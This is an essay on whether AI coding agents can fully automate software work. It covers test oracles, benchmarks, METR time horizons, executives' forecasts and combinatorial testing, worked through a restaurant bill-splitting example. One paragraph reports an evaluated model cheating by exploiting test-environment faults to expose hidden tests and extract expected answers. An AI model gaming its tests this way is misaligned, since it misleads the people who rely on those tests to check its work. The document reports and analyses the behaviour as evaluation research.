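# Can AI agents take humans out of software work? Full automation and the problem of special cases

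## What people do in software work and what a special case is

Software engineering is the work of turning a request for a program, or for a change to one, into something people can use and rely on. Coding agents now do a growing share of this work. These are language models that read a codebase (all the files of a program), edit files, run commands and repeat these steps until the agent marks the task as done. AI developers are betting that such agents will soon turn a request into a running product with no person writing, checking or correcting the code.

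AI agents handle common software behaviour well enough that full automation is worth taking seriously. The doubts mostly concern inputs that come up once in a thousand uses, and features that work on their own but fail when combined.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose diners using a restaurant app keep asking for a way to split the bill. The first step is to write a specification, a statement of what the software should do. The product manager writes, "Given the total and the number of people, return what each person owes, in whole cents. The shares must add up to the total." Like most specifications, this one is incomplete.

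An engineer then writes the function and some tests, which are short programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. She submits both as a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual steps: automated checks run, colleagues comment line by line, the engineer revises, and someone merges the change once the required reviews and checks are satisfied. A reviewer of this function might ask what happens if the number of people is zero. After the merge, someone authorises the release and someone monitors the live app. When a diner complains about a wrong amount, someone finds the fault and fixes it through another pull request.

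The share of time developers spend coding depends on what counts as coding. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, put coding at about 11% of working time, meetings and communication at 12%, debugging at 9%, design at 6% and code review at 5%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which gives the size of the Microsoft sample as 484, also cites an industry survey in which coding exceeds 60% when it includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). An agent that did all the coding could therefore take over about a tenth of the work under the narrow definition, or more than half under the broad one.

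In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to rebuilding the software development lifecycle around agents, the agent drafts the specification, plan, code and tests. A product owner accepts the specification, an engineer approves the plan, a code owner approves the merge, and a named person must authorise a release to production. Anthropic sells the agent, so the guide is partly advocacy, but it still includes human approval at all four steps.

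### Four meanings of "no human in the loop"

A human in the loop is a person who must act before work can go on, so the term is vague unless one says which action is required. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, adopted a human-in-the-loop policy after a rise in low-value submissions made with language models during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may use any tool they like, so a model may write all of the code. But the contributor must read and review all of it before asking others to, must be able to answer questions about it, and is fully accountable for it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains build files.

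At its mildest, taking humans out of software work can mean that no person writes the code, and in places this is close to true. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reports that the company's model Claude writes about 80% of the code merged there. Clinton says engineers now direct the work, decide what it should achieve and are responsible for final approval.

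It is a larger step if nobody reviews the code either. Clinton describes Anthropic as partway there, with several agents reviewing each pull request, people reviewing regulated or critical code, and people checking a risk-weighted sample of the automated approvals for the rest. The volume of changes to review creates pressure to go further. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Software Engineering* that many agent-written changes were not fit to merge and that each failed check required a demanding human review, which made reviewers the bottleneck.

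Someone who never reads code can still try the product. They could split a bill in the restaurant app and notice that a cent is missing. Removing people in a third sense means that nobody checks the result between one request and the next. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that in ordinary use, the user checks the agent's work by hand and then writes the next prompt. It also describes loops that start on a schedule or in response to an event, with no person present. For example, an hourly run collects bug reports from a chat channel, fixes the bugs and has another agent judge the fixes. If an error slips through one run, the next run builds on code that contains it.

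Last, there may be nobody who decides what is wanted or answers for failures. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into outcomes they care about, from a "how loop", which produces the code. Morris's humans outside the loop are outside only the how loop. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, also says that someone still chooses the problem and the architecture, sets the quality bar, and decides when the evidence is good enough to ship. Clinton also keeps accountability with people. A company could remove the writer, the reviewer and the tester and still have someone who makes these decisions and answers for failures, so two people can agree on all the facts about software work and still disagree about whether it is "fully automated".

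### How a coding agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The agent puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, ordinary software runs the command and appends the output to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer text. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, and control returns to the user.

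The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, checks and feedback. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits those files, and runs the tests again. The harness also determines when a person must approve an action. Depending on the setting, it may ask before every edit and command, or use an automatic classifier to block risky actions and let the rest go ahead.

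An agent given the two sentences about splitting a bill might find the file that computes totals, add a function, write a test that splits €60.00 four ways, run it, see it pass and stop. The agent corrects itself only in response to the results of what it runs or reads. Nothing in that run divides by zero, so no error message enters the prompt.

By default, the model decides when to stop. A user can instead set an explicit goal. Anthropic explains that a second model then checks whether the goal has been met each time the first tries to finish, and sends it back to work until the goal is met or a set number of attempts runs out. Measurable goals, such as a number of tests passed, work best. They make the stopping point firmer, but they also make the quality of the result depend on the tests.

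Long sessions can also cause an agent to lose instructions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. If the product manager mentioned refunds only in the first message, that remark could be gone by the time the agent reached the refund code.

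### Tests and what makes them right

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, its output, and an oracle that decides whether the output is correct. The paper's example is a function that recognises leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. An oracle based on that written rule requires the function to reject 1900 and accept 2000. Other oracles use a different reference, such as a trusted older program or the current code. An oracle based on the current code catches later changes but misses existing bugs. If the bill function had lost a cent from the start, a test that copied its output would treat the wrong result as correct.

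Most programs lack a rule as complete as the one for leap years. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from what happens in a test to true or false, so it gives no verdict on some behaviour. They write that where no automatic source of verdicts is adequate, the final source is a human, who may know informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

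Researchers use the same machinery to score coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built what became the standard benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the pull requests that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and must pass after it, so they show whether the agent did what the issue asked for. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must keep passing, so they show whether the agent broke something else. In the restaurant app, a test that splits €60.00 four ways would be fail-to-pass, and the existing tests of the tax calculation would be pass-to-pass.

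An agent resolves a task when its change passes all the tests for that task, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. The best model in October 2023 resolved 1.96% of tasks, a figure that is now out of date. The agent sees the issue and the code, but *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) points out that the tests are hidden. This means the agent is scored on tests it cannot see, so it cannot shape its code to fit them.

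Hidden tests can still be incomplete. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the human fix had touched. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on changes from three tools and found that an average of 7.8% of the changes that had counted as correct were wrong. Even the full set of tests covers only cases that some developer had already thought of.

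### Splitting the bill

When four people split a €60.00 bill, the function returns €15.00 each and needs no special handling. A special case, also called an edge case, is an input, state or environment that needs different handling from the common one, and splitting a bill involves several.

Suppose three people share €100.00. Dividing and rounding gives €33.33 each, or €99.99 in all. This is wrong because the specification's second sentence requires the shares to add up to the total, and an agent that checked its work against that sentence could find the error without help. One sample rule in Anthropic's playbook requires exact decimals for money, which prevents the tiny errors of binary fractions but would not restore the missing cent. Somebody has to pay €33.34, and the specification doesn't determine who. A test that required the first person on the list to pay it would reject a program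 that charged the last person instead, though either choice satisfies the specification. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem in sorting, where a test that requires equal items to be in a particular order can impose a requirement that nobody stated.

If a diner clears the field for the number of people, the function receives zero. In Python the division stops with an error, while in JavaScript it returns infinity, which may well appear on the screen as the amount due. The specification again gives only part of the answer. It rules out every amount, because the shares of no people cannot add up to €60.00, but it doesn't determine what the app should do instead. The app could show a message, keep the old number or grey out the button. An agent might also run the function and record its output as the expected result. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution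 in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes this failure: such an expectation can be consistent and still unsafe, because the input lies outside what the description covers.

The hardest case involves two more features. The restaurant takes €20 off any bill of €100 or more, and the app can refund a dish that a diner sends back. Each feature passes its own tests. Four friends order a €30 dish each, so the discount reduces their bill from €120 to €100, and each pays €25. Then one dish goes back. If the app refunds the menu price, the diner gets €30, which is €5 more than they paid. If it refunds what the diner paid, the diner gets €25. Or the app could recompute the bill, which is now €90 and too small for the discount, so the group has overpaid by only €10. This is an interaction, behaviour that appears only when two or more conditions or features combine. A program that simply ran the two features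 one after the other would refund €30, even though nobody had chosen that rule.

| Case | What the specification settles | What somebody must decide |
|---|---|---|
| €60.00, four people | €15.00 each | nothing |
| €100.00, three people | whole cents that add up to €100.00 | who pays the extra cent |
| €60.00, zero people | no amount is right | what the app does instead |
| discount, then refund | shares must add up to the new total | what the new total is, and who gets the money back |

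Osmani warns of a similar case. A person asks an agent to add a login provider, but the screen only has room for three, so the agent removes an existing one that customers wanted. The tests can all still pass.

A case that needs a decision may not need a person at that moment. A model has seen many billing systems in training and may pick the rule the restaurant would have picked. Mughal and Bilal count a model's own knowledge as one possible authority for an oracle, though one with no external reference behind it. An agent can also list its open questions and wait, as the playbook's sample documents do, but then someone has to answer them. Full automation therefore requires agents to find the cases that the specification already settles, and to notice the ones it doesn't before they write code that settles them by accident. Does success on common behaviour carry over to such cases when no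 person is there to think of them?

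## Forecasts of full automation and the measurements behind them

Several people who build coding agents expect software work to be fully automated and have put dates on their forecasts. The best-known forecasts come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His first dates have passed and the next falls in January 2027, so readers can compare the forecasts with what agents do now.

### What the developers predicted

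In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes and checks the forecast. Amodei added that the programmer would still need to specify the app and its overall design. His forecast therefore took people out of only the writing of code, which is the mildest sense of taking them out of the loop.

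Amodei expected automation to go further. According to Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, he said AI would make programmers more productive as long as some small pieces of the work still needed a human, but that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems". He gave no date. The case for full automation rests mainly on this idea that later models will be able to do whatever agents are bad at today. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, disagreed the same week. He expected AI to write 20 to 30% of code, because alongside the simple uses there are complicated ones where automated programming makes no sense.

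The January 2026 forecast went further. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) reports that Amodei told *The Economist* in Davos that models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, or between July 2026 and January 2027. Small quotes a social media post that describes the models doing this work "end-to-end", which would cover everything from the request to the release, but the phrase does not appear in the words Small attributes directly to Amodei. Amodei also said he was unsure how fast the change would come, and mentioned engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code and only edit what the model writes, which means they still review its work.

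In February 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, predicted that the title of software engineer would "start to go away" by the end of the year, with "builder" replacing it (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). He also expected many other companies to have Claude write all of their code by then. A team at OpenAI has built a product with no hand-written code, and Cherny had not edited a line by hand since November 2025. But he still checked the code, and said it was too early to be "totally hands-off", especially with a program that many people run.

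OpenAI has set dates for a related goal, automating AI research, much of which is software work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which is also meant to work under human supervision.

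### Lines of code and the rest of the job

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked Amodei's 90% forecast a little over seven months after he made it. By then he had said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said that it held "on many teams", though "not uniformly". Redwood concluded from public statements and private conversations with staff that AI was writing about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. The share would be closer to 90% if it included every useful line, even in scripts run once and thrown away. Redwood judged that the forecast had failed even on the charitable reading that it was only about Anthropic, and expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after it was made. Clinton's figure of about 80% of merged code is well above Redwood's estimate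 but still below 90%.

What a forecast measures matters more than whether its date was off by some months. Suppose agents write 90% of the code and save 90% of the time people spent coding. If coding was 11% of the job, as in the survey of Microsoft developers, engineers do about 1.1 times as much work. If it was 60%, as in the industry survey with the broader definition, they do about 2.2 times as much. Both estimates are generous, because the last 10% of lines may well be the hardest to write.

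Redwood guessed that having AI write 90% of code would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. A reader objected that merged code has already met a team's quality standards, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times. By the arithmetic above, a fourfold gain is possible only if coding took up at least 83% of the job. Given the surveys, a gain that large is unlikely unless agents also took over much of the design, review and communication.

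### How long a task can an agent finish?

A better measure would be to give an agent whole tasks and record which ones it completes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this and sums up the results in a number called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do.

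METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating its success rate to task length. The curve falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is always shorter. Both horizons measure difficulty by how long a task takes a person. The agent usually takes several times less time when it succeeds.

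Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon on record in January 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That month Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. By early March Cotra considered the forecast far too low and expected more than 100 hours by December.

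METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of the findings, which says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. From 2019 through 2025, they doubled a little less than twice a year, so they grew less than fourfold annually. A working week is about 40 hours, so Cotra's January forecast was too low, and the March figure of 100 hours was probably too high.

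Agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks may be able to complete much longer projects. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on the one before. A month of work divides more easily, and teams always divide a project that takes years. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, these agents could keep a project of any size moving, with some acting as managers and handing out the pieces. Agents are also cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Cotra thought in March that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a compiler.

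Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. In the restaurant app, for example, one agent could build the discount and another the refund, and both could pass their tests, but neither agent's task would cover the €5 overpayment.

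### Why the measurements are becoming less certain

The title of METR's November report adds that the capabilities it measures "are getting harder to measure". The simplest reason is a shortage of hard tasks. When METR tested Opus 4.6, the suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks left to distinguish strong models, the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Before the November update, METR warned on its own page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

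In a June evaluation, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper bound on what the model could do. METR nevertheless judged it unlikely to be able to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

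The human times used for comparison also become less reliable as tasks get longer. Few professionals can spend weeks on a test problem, so METR more often has to estimate how long the longest tasks would take them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The speed of growth is therefore better established than the level. For long tasks, *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* recommends additional measures, in particular the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to finish a task.

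Choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Fithian (2026) questions the time-horizon measure itself in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects how to interpret the early part of the trend, because above 30 minutes the relation is close to the straight line that METR assumes.

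Some agents also cheat on evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The model had exploited faults in the test environment, in one case to reveal information about a hidden test suite and in another to extract source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. This also matters for unsupervised work, because an agent that games the tests in an evaluation could do the same to tests that replace a human reviewer.

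Finally, a large part of engineering has no automatic score. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and the people who set the times start with little or no background, like new hires. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result than when a program scores it. In its November update, METR tried to measure some work of this kind. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, where models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much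 of the progress in coding because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is slow to confirm or hard to define.

### What a 50% horizon says about reliability

An agent that succeeds half the time is of little use if nobody checks its work. A company would want a success rate closer to 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If an agent failed one task in a hundred through its own mistakes and one more in a hundred were broken, its measured failure rate would double.

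One can estimate the 99% horizon by making an assumption. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, with hours again measured in human working time. If its 50% horizon is *H*, its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is 0.5 to the power *t*/*H*. The longest task that it finishes with probability *p* is then

*t* = *H* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

For the 100 hours that Cotra expected by the end of 2026, the formula gives 100 × 0.01005 / 0.6931, or about 1.45 hours, at 99% success.

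| Success rate | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 100 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 hours |
| 80% | 32 hours |
| 90% | 15 hours |
| 99% | 1.45 hours |
| 99.9% | 9 minutes |

So an agent that completed jobs of 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work, half the time would be 99% reliable only on jobs of less than an hour and a half. An optimist can answer that this is only a delay. The two horizons differ by a factor of 69, or about six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 100 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

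METR's data do not support the assumption of a constant failure rate, however. Whether GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded depended mostly on which task it had. Its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each hour had carried the same risk of failure on every task, GPT-5 would have had a 63% chance of success on each attempt at a 90-minute task, and would have succeeded six times in a row on about one such task in fifteen. For longer tasks, the share would have been smaller still.

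If a company could tell beforehand which tasks belonged to the reliable third, it could leave those to the agent now, but METR's figures do not show how to tell. Retrying does little for a task that the agent always gets wrong, whereas under a constant failure rate a second or third attempt would often work.

Uneven difficulty also makes the estimate of 1.45 hours too high, because unusually risky tasks cause failures even when they are short. If 2% of tasks of every length contain a special case that the agent always mishandles, its success rate can never exceed 98%, and it has no 99% horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concludes that METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long because its model leaves out differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. It also finds that this delays forecasts by no more than about a year, since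 it lowers the whole curve without slowing its growth. That limit on the delay depends on better models improving as fast on the hard tasks as on the others, and they might not do so on the special case in the 2%.

### Results on real work

Results on paid jobs and on companies' own tasks avoid some of these problems. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent passes a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

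That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, on work that was not simplified for automatic scoring. It is strong evidence that agents are improving on more than tidy tests. However, the index covers many kinds of remote work besides software, so it does not give a rate for engineers' tasks. The best agent's work also still falls below the professional standard almost six times out of ten.

OpenAI has published results for tasks that its own employees gave to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. OpenAI concluded that people remain central to AI development. These tasks are demanding compared with ordinary software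 work, but they are also what the company's engineers and researchers needed done.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with METR's trend. Extending the trend with an index of benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap narrows to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google when the comparison uses the same models. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

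The comparison has weak points, some of which Naam discusses. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies and has not released comparable data. If some of the internal tasks were impossible, they would also keep an 80% horizon low no matter how good the agent was. But the choice of index can't entirely explain a gap of 30 times or more, and the gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messy work.

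OpenAI's numbers also fit badly with a constant failure rate. If an agent had an 80% chance of finishing a 12-minute task and the risk of failure stayed constant, it would finish a three-hour task less than 4% of the time. The reported rate for tasks of about that length is 46%, more than ten times as high, though the 80% and 46% figures may not describe exactly the same models. Agents fail on short tasks and succeed on long ones surprisingly often, so a task's length is a poor guide to whether someone needs to check the result.

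Horizons also vary with the skills a task needs. In January METR (2026) noted that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived images poorly. Trying out an app on a screen is one such task, so an agent needs this skill as well as coding to replace the person who splits a bill in the restaurant app and looks at the amounts.

### Later dates, and a test for the January forecast

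Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it is better than any human expert, would happen before 2029. In a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he had argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, so automating the researchers speeds it up less than one might expect. He also argued that models lack abilities that people take for granted, such as pursuing a goal coherently over a long time.

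The second reason is weaker now that agents finish week-long tasks, though the results from inside OpenAI suggest that it still partly holds. Erdil's milestones are also broader than the automation of software engineering, which could come years earlier. Redwood's article has a more comparable forecast, made in autumn 2025, which gave a median of early 2032 for fully automating research engineering at the leading AI company and called a date before 2029 plausible. METR's trend has since been faster than Cotra expected. A forecast that most software work will be automated in the late 2020s looks easier to defend than either a forecast of 2040 or one of full automation by January 2027.

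Whether Amodei's January forecast comes true depends on how we measure "most, maybe all". Lines of code would be the wrong measure, for the reasons Redwood's check revealed. The number of engineers still employed would also be wrong, because the forecast was about what models could do. Amodei has complained that people thought the 90% forecast was false because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers.

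A fair test would draw tasks at random from the ordinary work of many companies, before anyone knew which tasks agents were good at. It would include finding bugs, reviewing changes and clarifying unclear requests, as well as writing code. Agents would get the same information as an engineer. A task would count as done if the result went into use without a person correcting it and still worked some months later. If agents did more than half of the work, weighted by the time engineers would have spent on it, the claim that they can do "most" of it would be true.

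Nobody has run such a test. The nearest results are OpenAI's 46% on research tasks and 25% on complex inference coding. Both fall short of "most", but this work is harder than average. The best agents of December 2026 may already pass on everyday software tasks. A random sample would be a weak check on whether agents can do "all" tasks. A sample of 300 has about a three in four chance of missing a situation that comes up in one task in a thousand, so an agent could pass every task in the sample and still get that situation wrong every time.

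## Why rare inputs and combinations escape code and tests

Tests miss special cases because software has far more combinations of inputs and settings than anyone usually tries, and because some of the inputs that cause failures rarely come up. Both reasons apply as much to code written by people as to code written by agents.

### A program with 20 settings

Suppose the restaurant app has 20 settings that each restaurant can turn on or off, such as discounts, refunds, tips and split bills. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. An engineer who tested one a minute, day and night, would need about two years.

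If a failure depends on only two settings, far fewer tests will find it. A fault that appears whenever discounts and refunds are both on is present in a quarter of all configurations. To catch every such fault, the tests need to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of settings. Twenty settings form 190 pairs, which have 760 combinations, and eight tests can cover them all. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) explains how to construct these tests. In the first test, every setting is off. Each setting is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, and no two settings are on in the same four. Any two settings are on together at least once, because four plus four is more than seven. Since their sets of four differ, each is also on at least once while the other is off. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so eight tests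 are enough even for 35 settings.

Faults that depend on more settings at once are harder to catch. Twenty on/off settings contain 38,760 groups of six, and each group has 64 patterns, which makes 2,480,640 six-way combinations. One test covers 38,760 of them, one from each group, so the eight tests cover at most an eighth. Random tests do better only in large numbers. Each random test has a 1 in 64 chance of including a given six-way combination, so 100 tests miss it with probability (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 21%. On average, they miss about half a million combinations.

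A computer can run many more tests than that. After about 935 random tests, only one six-way combination would remain untried on average, and a program that ran 1,000 configurations a second could run all 1,048,576 in under 20 minutes. Knowing the right result for each test is much harder. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, point out that 1,000 test inputs are of little help if nobody can determine the correct output for each.

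### How many conditions does a real failure need?

Whether six-way combinations matter depends on how real software fails. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. For example, the count is two if a microwave oven fails only when set to high power for 20 minutes. The paper compared the results with earlier studies of medical device recalls, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. No failure needed more than six conditions.

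The 2010 guide adds network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures that each number of conditions, or fewer, can trigger.

| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
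| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. One or two conditions trigger most failures, and progressively fewer need three or more. This may be because most decisions in code are simple. Of 7,685 branching and looping conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two. NIST's *Our Research Program* summarises later work on thousands of failure reports, which again found that all or nearly all failures involve at most six variables.

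This is encouraging for automation, because software can generate tests that cover every combination of up to six conditions. Testing only pairs is riskier, since it would have caught 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of the network security ones.

The evidence has gaps, though. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Bug reports also describe only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, so a fault that needs nine conditions may not have turned up yet. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports a much less favourable result for train-control software, where tests of all two-way combinations caught 52% of planted faults on average and tests of all four-way combinations caught only 60%. Planted faults may differ from natural ones, but Kuhn and colleagues had already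 warned that the method may work less well where the order of events matters. Order matters in the restaurant app too, since a refund before the diners pay is a different case from a refund afterwards. NIST's own page, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, does not guarantee that the method will find every defect.

A failure that needs only one condition can still escape testing. Kuhn and colleagues mention Ariane 5, whose software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the network and disabled the ship.

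### Rare failures and the rule of three

In the random tests above, each setting was on half the time, but real use is much less even. If each of six settings is on in one restaurant in ten, independently of the others, all six are on in one restaurant in a million. A fault that a random test would hit once in 64 tries could then take years to affect anyone.

The formula for the chance of seeing a rare failure appears in Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper. If a program fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

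1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 random tests. If the software is used a million times a day, the fault occurs about ten times a day. Developers see this when a product suddenly becomes popular. According to Kuhn and colleagues, components that have run for months without trouble begin to fail because new customers bring unusual combinations of values.

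The same formula limits what a clean test run can prove. Suppose a program passes *n* random tests. A program with failure rate *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of doing so. To find the rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* random tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, which is 3,000 failures a day for a program used a million times a day. Showing with the same confidence that a program fails less than once in 100,000 uses would take 300,000 tests without a failure.

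The rule applies only when tests are drawn at random from real use and each result is judged correctly. Someone who already suspects that zero diners will cause trouble needs only one test. Deliberate testing can therefore catch a suspected problem with far fewer tests, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the cases that nobody thought of.

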